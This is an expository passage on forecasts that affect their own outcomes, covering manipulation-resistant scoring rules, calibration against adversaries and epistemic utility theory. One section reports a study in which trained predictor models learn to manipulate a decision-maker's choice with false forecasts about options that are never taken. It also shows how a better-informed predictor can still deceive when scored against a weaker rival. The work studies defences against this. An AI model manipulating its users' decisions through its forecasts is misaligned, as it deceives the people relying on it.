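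Chan's solution is to stop rewarding accuracy. The charity would pay a flat fee and rely on the audit alone, so the consultant would do best by reporting 60%. But the auditor would have to know the true chance, as Chan acknowledges, and a charity with such an auditor would have little need for the consultant. Chan also acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the right one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

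Boeken and colleagues found a way to penalize only the lie without knowing the true chance in advance. It works when one forecast covers many similar cases. Suppose the consultant announces the same figure r for n appeals and a share s of them succeed. Her penalty is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The first part compares her forecast with the success rate that followed it. The second corrects for chance variation in that rate. On average, the penalty equals the squared misreporting error, with no added penalty for uncertainty. This average is 0.04 if she announces 100% and 0 if she announces 60%, so she no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable.

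The method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, which rules out one-off events such as a particular election. Because the expected penalty is zero at every fixed point, a forecaster choosing between a 6% and a 94% chance of bank failure would have no incentive to prefer either. The method therefore removes the incentive to favour predictable disasters, but it doesn't give her an incentive to avoid them.

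### Setting predictors against each other

The hospital could escape its dilemma by asking for both the patient's chance of dying with the extra care and the chance without it. The correct answers, 20% and 90%, don't depend on what the predictor says. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts make the problem well-posed whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice it is conditioned on.

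The predictor can now lie about the option that the hospital won't take. If it reports honestly, the unit provides the care, and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it says that 95% of patients will die with the care and 90% without, the unit withholds the care and the expected score improves to 0.09. The hospital can then check only the forecast for patients who don't get the care, which is correct. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a decision-maker always chooses the option she would prefer if she knew the truth. One could instead pay the predictor for good results, for example with a fee per surviving patient. But as Hudson notes, that requires stating precisely what counts as a good result, which is often hard.

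Hudson's alternative is to use two predictors and score each by how much it outperforms the other. If events become easier to predict, both do better by the same amount and the gain cancels out. Suppose one predictor reports that 95% of patients will die with the extra care, while the other reports the correct figure, 20%. The hospital judges each option by the more favourable of the two forecasts, so it provides the care. The first predictor's expected score is then worse than the second's by (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56. If both had reported 95%, either could gain the same amount by switching to 20%.

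The main theorem shows that when two or more predictors know the true chances, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Other equilibria may exist, but in all of them the decision-maker takes the option she would choose if she knew the true chances. Predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about the option she takes, but only a weak one about the others. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind achieves this result, and infers that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

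The options have to be specific enough. If a diner asks which restaurant she would enjoy most without saying what she would order, a predictor can still influence her choice of dish. The decision-maker can handle very detailed options by repeatedly splitting them into two groups and asking which group is better.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. With ordinary scoring, models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their forecasts across all the actions improved early and then got sharply worse. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked faster than removing the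 reward for influence when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the predictors have the same information. Suppose one of the hospital's predictors has the true chances, the other always forecasts 50%, and the unit averages their forecasts, which Hudson proves would work if both were fully informed. When the informed predictor reports honestly, the unit provides the extra care, and the predictor beats its rival by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If it instead forecasts that 95% of patients will die with the care, the averages become 72.5% with the care and 70% without. The unit then withholds the care, and the informed predictor wins by (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16. Its rival lacks the information to contradict the false forecast, and the hospital can't check it because no patient receives the care.

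## Can a forecaster stay calibrated against someone who reads her forecasts?

A forecaster with no reason to lie can still be wrong, and a Bayesian is poorly placed to discover it. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster whose credences obey the laws of probability, and who conditionalizes on each day's weather, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. For any infinite test set of days, such as Sundays or days after rain, she gives probability 1 to her average forecast matching the proportion of those days on which it rains. This holds as long as the tester decides whether to include each day before anyone knows its weather. Given what she knows each morning, she expects her error that day to be zero on average, so choosing days in advance should not favor errors in one direction.

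Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is as likely as not to exceed. According to her own probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum is higher than her figure on 800 days out of 1,000, a friend will conclude that she guesses too low, but she must attribute the results to an extremely improbable run of luck.

She also cannot correct her forecasts by consulting her record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days to which she gave 30%. She already knew this when she arrived at her next 30%, so changing it to 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster would be so confident of her own calibration, and he presented the result as a paradox for the theory.

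The theorem describes what she expects. Dawid also shows that she will in fact be calibrated if the weather comes from a process to which her prior gives some weight. This guarantee does not cover a world that her prior leaves out, including one where somebody is working against her.

### An opponent who controls the rain

Suppose an opponent makes it rain exactly when a forecaster's probability of rain is below 50%. In 1985, Oakes (in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*) and Dawid (in a comment on that paper) used such opponents to show that no prior yields calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of weather.

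Let the forecaster treat the days as independent and begin by regarding every long-run frequency of rain as equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, conditionalization gives a forecast of (r + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule. Her first ten days go like this:

| Day | Forecast of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | dry |
| 2 | 33% | rain |
| 3 | 50% | dry |
| 4 | 40% | rain |
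| 5 | 50% | dry |
| 6 | 43% | rain |
| 7 | 50% | dry |
| 8 | 44% | rain |
| 9 | 50% | dry |
| 10 | 45% | rain |

It never rained when the forecaster said 50%, and it always rained when she gave a lower probability. Another method would not help her, because the opponent responds to her forecasts much as the government did in the epidemic example, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points.

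If the forecaster always forecasts the same thing after the same history, her opponent can work out the forecast before she announces it, so he doesn't need to see it.

Oakes's own opponent is subtler. He sets only the chance of rain, using this response function:

f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½
f(x) = 1 − x if x is above ½

A forecast of 30% makes the chance of rain 80%, and a forecast of 60% makes it 40%. There is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that equals the chance it produces, so whichever figure she uses repeatedly, the frequency of rain on those days will approach a different figure. A continuous response would have a fixed point by the intermediate value theorem, as shown earlier, but this one has none because it drops from 1 to just under ½ at a forecast of ½.

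How wrong the forecaster must be depends on the chances of rain on either side of the jump. Against Oakes's function, a forecaster who always says 50.1% makes the chance 49.9%, so she is off by only 0.2 percentage points. The opponent in the table switches from certain rain to no chance of rain, so no forecast is close to the truth.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a logic of induction. In a simplified version, take any computable rule that gives a probability that the next ball from an urn will be red. Now define a sequence in which the next ball is red if the rule gives red a probability below one half, and is some other colour otherwise. The rule never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half. Yet the sequence is also computable, so a second rule could predict it perfectly by simulating the first. Logicians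 call this a diagonal argument, after Cantor's method of constructing an infinite sequence that differs from every sequence on a list. Putnam objected that any given rule must miss some pattern that another rule could learn. In Oakes and Dawid's argument, the forecaster fails even at the more modest aim of calibration, which requires her to get her frequencies right but not to find the pattern.

### Are the sequences that defeat her rare?

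A forecaster may not be able to dismiss such weather as a peculiar case. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes an exchange about this between Dawid and the statistician Mark Schervish. Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many possible sequences of weather, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable system is miscalibrated. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

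Dawid replied that an uncountable set can still be negligible. His theorem shows that every Bayesian gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which she is miscalibrated. If her system is computable, that set includes the sequences that defeat all computable systems, so she gives those probability zero too.

Belot answers with a different measure of size, taken from topology, which can be explained as a game. Two players take turns forever, each writing down the weather for any finite number of further days. Player 1 wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting infinite sequence, and Player 2 wants the opposite. If Player 2 can always win, topologists call the set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated *meagre*, and they call the sequences outside it typical.

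Player 2 can always win. On each turn she makes it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error reaches 25 percentage points on either the days with forecasts below 50% or the remaining days. This takes at most about three times as many days as have already passed. Player 1 can bring the average errors back down on his next turn, but Player 2 will then raise one of them again, so they never both stay small. The forecaster therefore fails on typical sequences, even if the test is only whether her forecasts below 50% and her forecasts of 50% or more are each right on average.

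An outcome can be "typical" in this sense and still be unlikely. By the same standard, it is typical for the proportion of heads in an endless series of coin tosses never to converge, because Player 2 could keep adding long runs of heads and then of tails. With a fair coin, the probability of this is zero. Belot says, in separate work on Bayesian self-confidence, that the relations between these notions of smallness are complex.

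His conclusion is about rationality rather than what to expect tomorrow. He argues that if rationality requires us to be Bayesians, it also requires us to be certain that we will succeed at a task, even though we know that success is rare among the possibilities. He sees no special problem for statisticians whose reason for using Bayesian methods is that they work.

A Bayesian can reply that she has to be certain of something. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* points out that when there are uncountably many possibilities, no one can hold non-extreme credences about every event. So Belot's complaint has to be that she shouldn't be certain of her own calibration. Dawid's reply works well if the weather doesn't depend on her forecasts, but this certainty is clearly bad when she faces an opponent, because someone who chooses the weather based on her forecasts will produce a sequence to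 which she gave probability zero.

### Choosing the forecast at random

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can make her long-run calibration error as small as she likes by drawing each forecast at random. For example, she might announce 30% with probability ½ and 60% otherwise. The result holds even against an *adaptive adversary*, who chooses each day's weather based on all her past forecasts. He may also know her method and the odds of each draw, as long as he chooses the day's weather before he sees which forecast she drew.

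Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a particularly simple way to do it. The forecaster uses a fixed list of figures, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one she keeps a running total of the excess rain:

excess = rainy days after that forecast − forecast × number of times she used it

If some figure has an excess of exactly zero, she announces it. Suppose none does. She has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 11 of them, so the excess is 11 − 8 = 3. She has said 50% on 30 days and it rained on 14 of them, so the excess is 14 − 15 = −1. She measures how bad her record is by summing the squares of all the excesses, and she wants to keep that sum from growing quickly.

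If she announced 40% and it rained, the excess of 3 would become 3.6 and the sum of squares would rise by 3.96. If she announced 50% and it stayed dry, the excess of −1 would become −1.5 and the sum would rise by 1.25. An opponent who knew which figure was coming could choose the weather accordingly. So she draws between them with odds inversely proportional to the size of the excesses, giving 40% a probability of ¼ and 50% a probability of ¾. The expected change in the sum is now

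rain: ¼ × 3.96 − ¾ × 0.75 ≈ 0.43
dry: −¼ × 2.24 + ¾ × 1.25 ≈ 0.38

The opponent gains almost nothing by choosing rain over a dry day, or the reverse. If it rains, the forecaster will probably have announced 50%, and she needs more rain on her 50% days to be calibrated. If it is dry, there is some chance that she will have announced 40%, and she needs less rain on those days.

If no excess is zero, she can always find a suitable pair of neighbours. The excess can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so it must change from positive to negative somewhere between.

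If her forecasts were persistently wrong by a fixed amount, the sum of squares would grow with the square of the number of days. Hedging prevents this but leaves an error that depends on the gaps between the figures on her list. Foster and Hart's refined version cuts the long-run error to half a gap, which is five percentage points in this example and would be half a point if her list used whole percentages.

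### Forecasts that leak

All this depends on hiding the draw until the opponent has acted. A forecaster could keep today's figure secret until then, but people usually publish forecasts so that others can read them before acting. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts *leaky* if the opponent learns them before he acts. No method can guarantee ordinary calibration when forecasts are leaky, because the opponent in the ten-day example can defeat any method.

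*Smooth calibration* relaxes the standard by pooling nearby forecasts. Ordinary calibration judges forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately. Suppose it rained on 80 of the 100 days when a forecaster said 29.99%, but on only 10 of the 200 days when she said 30.01%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but over all 300 days it rained 90 times, or 30%, which is close to both. To judge a forecast of 30% under smooth calibration, the tester gives full weight to days when she said exactly 30% and gradually less weight to days when her forecast was further away.

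Against the opponent who makes it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%, she can now forecast 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. Half the days will be rainy, and all her forecasts will be close to 50%. Laplace's rule happens to do much the same. If the ten-day table continued, the rule's forecasts would alternate between 50% and a number that slowly rises towards 50%.

Laplace's rule isn't guaranteed to stay calibrated. Suppose the weather alternated between wet and dry spells, each as long as all the days before it. Under Laplace's rule, the share of rainy days among those with forecasts near 50% would swing between about one third and two thirds forever. Foster and Hart prove that a better method can keep the smoothed error below any chosen level against every opponent. The method uses no random draws, so it still works if the opponent sees or computes each forecast in advance,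 and it needs only a fixed number of recent days. If the opponent follows a fixed continuous response function, the method must also find that function's approximate fixed points, since any other forecast used often would show up as an error.

Pooling nearby forecasts loses information that matters for some decisions. Suppose a traveller minds getting wet exactly as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing, so she takes one whenever the forecast is at least 50%. If the forecasts alternate between 50.01% and 49.99% and the opponent responds as before, she will carry her umbrella on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. She could halve her mistakes by ignoring the forecasts and always carrying it. In their later paper, Foster and Hart suggest that people should change their behaviour gradually around such a threshold, choosing at random when the forecast is close to it. The traveller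 would then be wrong only about half the time. Smooth calibration is a good enough standard for people who act this way, but not for someone who switches abruptly at 50%.

### Leaving a sceptic nothing to bet on

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, reach a similar result by imagining a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. Each day he announces how much he would stake on rain at every possible forecast p. If his stake is S(p), he gains

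S(p) × (1 − p) if it rains
−S(p) × p if it is dry

A negative stake is a bet on dry weather. If the forecasts are good, the bettor shouldn't be able to get rich by betting at the odds they imply. We can therefore write a test of the forecasts as a betting strategy, and use his winnings to measure how badly the forecasts have failed.

The forecaster sees the stakes before she chooses p. Provided that S is continuous, she can make sure that he never gains:

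- If S(p) is zero for some p, she announces that p and there is no bet.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, she announces 100%. He is backing rain at a price that leaves nothing to win.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, she announces 0%.

By continuity, these are the only possibilities. The weather may be as hostile as it likes.

Suppose she has used only two figures, with an excess of 3 rainy days at 40% and of −1 at 50%. The sceptic's stake is the sum of the two excesses, each multiplied by a weight that falls steadily from 1 at its own figure to 0 at a distance of 20 points. At a forecast of 50% his stake would be 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5, so he would bet on rain. At 60% it would be −0.5, so he would bet against it. At 55% the two parts are 0.75 and −0.75, which cancel, so she can safely announce 55%. With the same excesses, the randomizing forecaster chose randomly between 40% and 50%.

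*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that the same step works for many other goals, such as doing almost as well as the best of several experts. The forecaster lists the errors she wants to avoid and adds up those she has made so far. She then chooses a forecast for which neither outcome would make the total much worse. If that forecast isn't 0% or 100%, she can find it by repeatedly halving the range in which the stake changes sign.

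Vovk and colleagues also consider the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. Against this opponent, their method's forecasts converge to 50%. The forecasts just below 50% and those just above are still miscalibrated when checked separately, but someone who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places can't tell.

### How fast the errors shrink

Long-run calibration is of little use if it takes too many rounds to reach. To measure progress toward it, researchers add up the excesses for all the figures the forecaster has used, ignoring their signs. In the ten-day example the total is 5.4. The total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, if the forecaster stays miscalibrated, and more slowly if she is calibrated.

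Foster and Vohra's approach gives a total error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains one way to get this bound. If the forecaster chooses among m different figures, the spacing between them adds about T/m to the error, and controlling all their excesses at once adds about √(mT). Increasing m reduces the first amount and raises the second, and they balance when m is T^(1/3). Over a million rounds, she would use about 100 figures and have a total error of around 10,000, or an average of one percentage point a round.

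An opponent can force an error of order √T by tossing a fair coin, since the number of heads in a million tosses typically differs from half a million by several hundred. For more than two decades, nobody improved on this lower bound or on the upper bound of $T^{2/3}$. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) raised it to T^0.54389 and also lowered the upper bound for the first time, by an unspecified amount.

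They did so by turning the problem into a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row of cells. The other may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and must then put a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few. Each cell stands for a narrow range of forecasts, and a plus means that it has rained too often after forecasts in that range. The second player may erase pluses to the right because, if the chance of rain is lower on a later day, the forecaster can repeat the old, higher forecast and reduce the excess. A good strategy for erasing signs gives a good forecasting method.

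The proof showed that such a method exists but gave no practical way to run it. Zhang gave an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as T^(7/2). Computer scientists count that as efficient, although a million rounds would take more than 10²¹ steps. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288.

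Researchers have now settled the corresponding question for smooth calibration. In 2024, Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can keep the total smoothed error to order √T, but they could only show that an opponent can force error of order T^(1/3). Tossing fair coins is a surprisingly weak strategy for the opponent. If heads have come up more often than the forecaster predicted, she can forecast slightly above 50% for the next few tosses and cancel the difference while adding very little error.

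Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, close the gap with an opponent who makes this trick expensive. He keeps track of S, the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of her forecasts, and sets the chance of rain at

½ + S/(4r), where r = √T/3

Over a million rounds, r is about 333. If S has reached 100, the chance of rain is 57.5%, and to bring S down she has to forecast more than that, perhaps 65%. When S is negative, she has to forecast less than the true chance to bring it back up. If she does this often, her high forecasts will be noticeably too high and her low ones too low. If she doesn't, S will probably reach r or −r by chance at some point. The opponent then makes it rain every day if S reached r, or never if it reached −r, and no forecast can move S back toward zero. Either way, she ends up with an error of order √T.

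The table shows the exponents, with their values for a million rounds. It leaves out constant factors, which can be large or small.

| Standard | Forecaster can guarantee | Opponent can force |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, 1998 | T^(2/3), 10,000 | T^(1/2), 1,000 |
| Ordinary calibration, 2026 | T^0.663, 9,500 | T^0.544, 1,800 |
| Smooth calibration, 2024 | T^(1/2), 1,000 | T^(1/3), 100 |
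| Smooth calibration, 2026 | T^(1/2), 1,000 | T^(1/2), 1,000 |

The figures for ordinary calibration assume that the opponent can't see the current forecast, but smooth calibration is possible even when he can. Ji and Gu cite a 2025 method that uses no random draws and works for every possible sequence of weather. Over a million days, its forecasts would have to change by at most 2,001 in total, an average of about 0.2 percentage points a day, to become perfectly calibrated.

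### A good record without foresight

In all of these methods, the forecaster looks only at her past errors and chooses her next forecast so that its error will offset them. The methods would therefore work equally well on coin tosses, election results or an adversary's choices. Foster and Hart say "backcasting" would be a better name for this. In the proofs behind the best rates for ordinary calibration, she sometimes knows the true chance of rain but announces a different figure to improve her calibration record.

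Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example. Suppose a forecaster only wants her average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain. Each day, she can predict with certainty whatever happened the day before, starting with "dry". After T days, the two averages will differ by at most 1/T. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a dry one, she will be wrong every day after the first. After 100 days, her average forecast will be 49% and the frequency of rain 50%, but her Brier score will be 0.99, almost the worst possible.

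Full calibration rules out that absurdity, but as Dawid noted, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day still passes. The methods can still appear to learn. Vovk and colleagues tried their method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts for the random bits were almost exactly those of Laplace's rule, and they moved fairly quickly towards zero when the ones stopped appearing. The method did well because the recent past in this data was a good guide to the near future, which the method can't guarantee.

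A forecaster with useful evidence can include it in the test. Vovk and colleagues let the sceptic's stakes depend on what she knows that day as well as on her forecast. If he may bet separately on days with a falling barometer, she has to be calibrated on those days too. If it rains more often on those days than on others, she can no longer give the same forecast every day. But an opponent who controls the rain can make the barometer useless for predicting it. She will still be calibrated if he can't see her random draws, but he can keep her expected Brier score at 0.25 or worse by tossing a coin to decide whether it rains.

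## What should one believe when the belief affects whether it is true?

A forecaster whose readers react to her forecasts can keep a forecast secret or announce one she doesn't believe. Neither protects her if somebody can read her mind and respond to the credence itself.

Hilary Greaves described several such cases in 2013 to challenge *epistemic utility theory*, which applies decision theory to belief. Its supporters hold that only accuracy makes credences good as credences, and they ask which credences do best by that measure. They had used this method to defend conditionalization and *probabilism*, the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability, but they had assumed that a person's credences don't affect the facts.

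### Alice, Bob and Emily

In the case that Greaves calls Promotion, Alice hopes for a better job, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. Alice is no actress, so he can tell how confident she is. If x is her credence that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. At 80% confidence her chance is 20%. Her expected Brier score is

(1 − x)³ + x³

which is lowest, at 0.25, when x is one half. That is also the only fixed point, so Alice gets the best expected score from the one credence that matches the chance it produces.

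In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and if his credence in success is x, his chance of success is also x. Every credence is now a fixed point, but Bob's expected score is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at a credence of one half and a perfect 0 at a credence of 0 or 1. Greaves had conflicting intuitions about this case. Certainty of success or of failure guarantees a perfect match with the truth, but any other credence would also be the right one to have, given the chance that goes with it.

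In the case called Imps, an agent can make her other beliefs more accurate by adopting one she can see is false. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. More children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* uses a simplified version with five children in the summerhouse. If Emily gives credence 0 to there being a child in front of her, all five will come out to play. If she has any other credence, each will toss a fair coin to decide whether to come out.

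If Emily believes her eyes, she is exactly right about the child on the grass, but the best she can do for the other five is a credence of one half in each, which scores 0.25 per child. Her average Brier score over the six propositions is 1.25/6, or about 0.21. If she instead manages to deny that the child is there and is certain that the other five will come out, she is completely wrong once and exactly right five times, so her average is 1/6, or about 0.17. (Marxen negates these scores so that higher is better, giving −0.21 and −0.17.) With four children in the summerhouse the two options would tie, and each additional child would increase the advantage of denial.

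Greaves's own version has ten other children, each of whom comes out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. Her total expected penalty is then 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which rises from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1, so even slight doubt about the child she can see would lower it.

### Evidential, causal and deliberational theories

To apply decision theory to such people, one must decide how their credences should enter the calculation. Greaves considered several answers, which parallel the positions in a long dispute about practical decisions.

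*Evidential* epistemic decision theory weights each possible state of the world by its probability given that the agent adopts the credence in question. *Causal* epistemic decision theory weights dependency hypotheses by how probable the agent finds them now. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of what would happen under each credence the agent could adopt.

The two theories agree about Alice, Bob and Emily, whose credences cause the results. They disagree when a credence indicates a result without causing it. Suppose the children in the summerhouse decided last night whether to come out, based on a prediction of what Emily would believe. Her denying that there is a child on the grass would then be evidence that the others are coming, so an evidential theorist would still recommend it. A causal theorist would not, because her denial can no longer affect whether they come out. The disagreement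 has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing after a predictor has acted.

The causal theory has trouble with the man at the party whose certainty that he is sober is only a symptom of drinking. If he assesses his options from his present state of mind, he will approve of staying certain. Under a *deliberational* theory, he treats his inclination towards a credence as evidence, revises his view of the facts and reassesses his options. He repeats this until he reaches a credence that he has no reason to change.

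Greaves found that a variant of the causal theory handled most of her cases well. But Joyce and Weatherson (2019) observe in *Accuracy and the Imps* that the imps case is a problem for every version she discussed. She took this as a sign that the ordinary idea of rational belief doesn't fit a theory that judges beliefs by their consequences.

### A proposition that rewards incoherence

Michael Caie argued in the same year that pursuing accuracy can even require an agent to break the laws of probability. Let P be the proposition that the agent's credence in P is below one half. P is true if her credence is 30% and false if it is 70%, and no credence matches the truth, just as no forecast did in the epidemic example.

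The agent also has a credence in not-P, and probabilism requires the two credences to add up to 1. Under that rule, her lowest possible average Brier score is 0.25, which she gets by giving 50% to each. If she instead gives 50% to P and 100% to not-P, P is false, because it is true only if her credence in it is below 50%. Her credence in not-P is then exactly right and her credence in P is off by 0.5, so her average score falls to 0.125. On Caie's argument, this incoherent pair of credences is rational.

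This result clashes with the best-known accuracy argument for probabilism, which the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. He proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate however the facts turn out. In this case, 25% in P and 75% in not-P will do:

| Credence in P and in not-P | Score if P is false | Score if P is true | Score once the credences have had their effect |
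|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 100% | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The coherent pair is more accurate in both middle columns, as Joyce's theorem guarantees. But an agent who switched to it would make P true and move from the top of one column to the bottom of the next. The theorem's comparison holds the truth of P fixed, so it doesn't help an agent who wants to end up accurate and knows that P depends on what she believes.

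### Conditionalization loses its defence too

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr finds the same gap in the accuracy argument for conditionalization. In her example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a pupil that only self-doubt can stop her from doing a handstand. Her chance of success will equal her credence that she will succeed. Before the lesson, the pupil's credence in success, given what the teacher has now told her, was one half, so conditionalization requires her credence to be one half now.

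With that credence she expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she became certain of either success or failure, that outcome would occur and she would score 0. So a pupil who wants the best expected accuracy should not conditionalize, whether she calculates it evidentially or causally.

Yet Greaves and David Wallace had proved in 2006 that conditionalization uniquely maximizes expected accuracy. Their proof is sound, but they calculate expected accuracy differently. For the pupil, their method keeps the chance of success at one half whichever credence she considers. Certainty of success then has an expected score of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for a credence of one half. That 0.5 would be correct only if she could become certain without affecting her chance of success.

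Carr concludes that epistemic utility theorists face a dilemma. If they count the effects of adopting a credence, as decision theorists normally count the effects of an act, they can still hold that rational belief aims at truth, but they must give up probabilism and conditionalization in cases like these. If they ignore the effects, they keep both rules but can no longer explain them as good ways of getting to the truth. She prefers to keep the rules, and thinks the theorists must then explain what their "expected accuracy" is and why anyone should maximize it.

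### Is accuracy a goal or a standard of fit?

Konek and Levinstein (2017) try to give such an account in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. They think Greaves's puzzles mix up judging Emily by how well her credences fit the world with judging her by how much accuracy she produces in coming to have them.

Konek and Levinstein borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes. Konek and Levinstein hold that a credence should fit the world, as the detective's notes should, whereas an act is valuable because it changes the world to fit our desires. If the detective slipped butter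 into the man's basket to match his notes, the notes would be accurate, but he would not have done his job well.

So causal decision theory is right for judging the act of adopting a credence, and someone who cared only about accuracy would have reason to take the imps' bribe. Taking it would be a practical choice, like talking oneself into trusting an unfaithful partner for the sake of the marriage. To judge the credences themselves, Konek and Levinstein use the agent's *unconditional* credences, which represent how she thinks things are, and leave out how things would change if she believed something else. On their account, she is irrational if she prefers another set of credences to her own, or should prefer it given her evidence.

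Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. Given what she can see, she should regard certainty that all six children are on the grass as more accurate than her own state, since it would be right about every one of them. That makes her irrational, even though the five would go back to tossing coins if she adopted the better state, and her average score would then worsen to about 0.42.

| Case | Credences that produce the best expected accuracy | Credences that Konek and Levinstein allow |
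|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | 0% or 100% | any |
| Imps, child in plain view | 0% | 100% |
| Caie's proposition | 50%, with 100% in its negation | none |

Their last verdict leaves a person with no rational option. Konek and Levinstein blame the world for this rather than the theory of rationality, because practical choices can leave a person in the same position. They imagine Betsy, who must press one of two buttons that can sense her preferences. Whichever button she prefers pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one pays $10 and the other nothing. She can't have a preference that she would endorse.

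The verdict on Imps faces a more serious difficulty. The Brier score is proper, so anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score best when she holds the facts fixed. This is true even of Emily if she has fully convinced herself that the grass is empty. To count her as irrational, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that she should defer to the chances that her evidence establishes, even where her own credences differ. They admit that the principle isn't fully general, because one could build a case that rewards people for false credences about the chances themselves. Respect for evidence, more than expected accuracy, seems to explain why Emily shouldn't give up a well-supported credence to gain accuracy elsewhere.

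Marxen argues against inferring how one should pursue a credence from what makes it valuable. Who owns a car isn't what makes it valuable, but a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market price would be foolish to ignore that the new one will lose value as soon as she owns it. Similarly, a person who aims at accurate credences should consider how adopting them will affect their accuracy.

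In Konek and Levinstein's analogy, a man wants to give his partner a present that she will want. He could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her desire socks. This might match the present to her desires more reliably than trying to work out what she would like, but most people would think he had missed the point of giving presents. Emily resembles the car trader if accuracy is a goal to bring about, and the man with the pill if accuracy is a standard that credences should meet by fitting the facts.

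The standard-of-fit view gives the better account of what Emily should believe about the child in front of her. If accuracy were a goal, it would apply to actions as well as beliefs. Konek and Levinstein point out that building a particle collider is an excellent way to make people's credences more accurate, but nobody is irrational in her beliefs for failing to build one. The drawback, which Carr identified, is that a person who keeps to the standard of fit will sometimes know that she could have ended up closer to the truth by abandoning it.

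### Counting every proposition

It may be possible to refuse this bribe without settling that question. Joyce and Weatherson argue that Greaves's calculation leaves out most of what Emily believes. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the first summerhouse child will come out, she must also deny that both children are on the grass. Both are, so she has made another mistake.

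Taking the bribe makes Emily more accurate about some compound propositions. For example, her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out rises from 25% to 100%, and both do come out. To weigh the gains against the losses, Joyce and Weatherson score every proposition built from the original ones with "and", "or" and "not". The ten-child version has 2,048 complete descriptions of who is on the grass, and so 2^2048 propositions.

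If Emily takes the bribe, she becomes certain of one complete description, which is false. Half of all propositions have the same truth value under that description as under the true one, so she is exactly right about those and completely wrong about the rest. Her average inaccuracy score is 0.5, the worst possible for anyone with coherent credences. If she believes what she sees instead, her average is just under 0.25. Taking the bribe would therefore roughly double her inaccuracy. With five children, it would raise her score from 0.24 to 0.5.

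Joyce and Weatherson support this way of counting with an example from weather forecasting. One forecaster expects a single storm, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Another forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. Scoring each day separately gives the first forecaster a total penalty of 1.125 and the second a penalty of 1, although the first was right that a storm was coming. Scoring compound propositions as well gives the first forecaster credit for predicting the storm.

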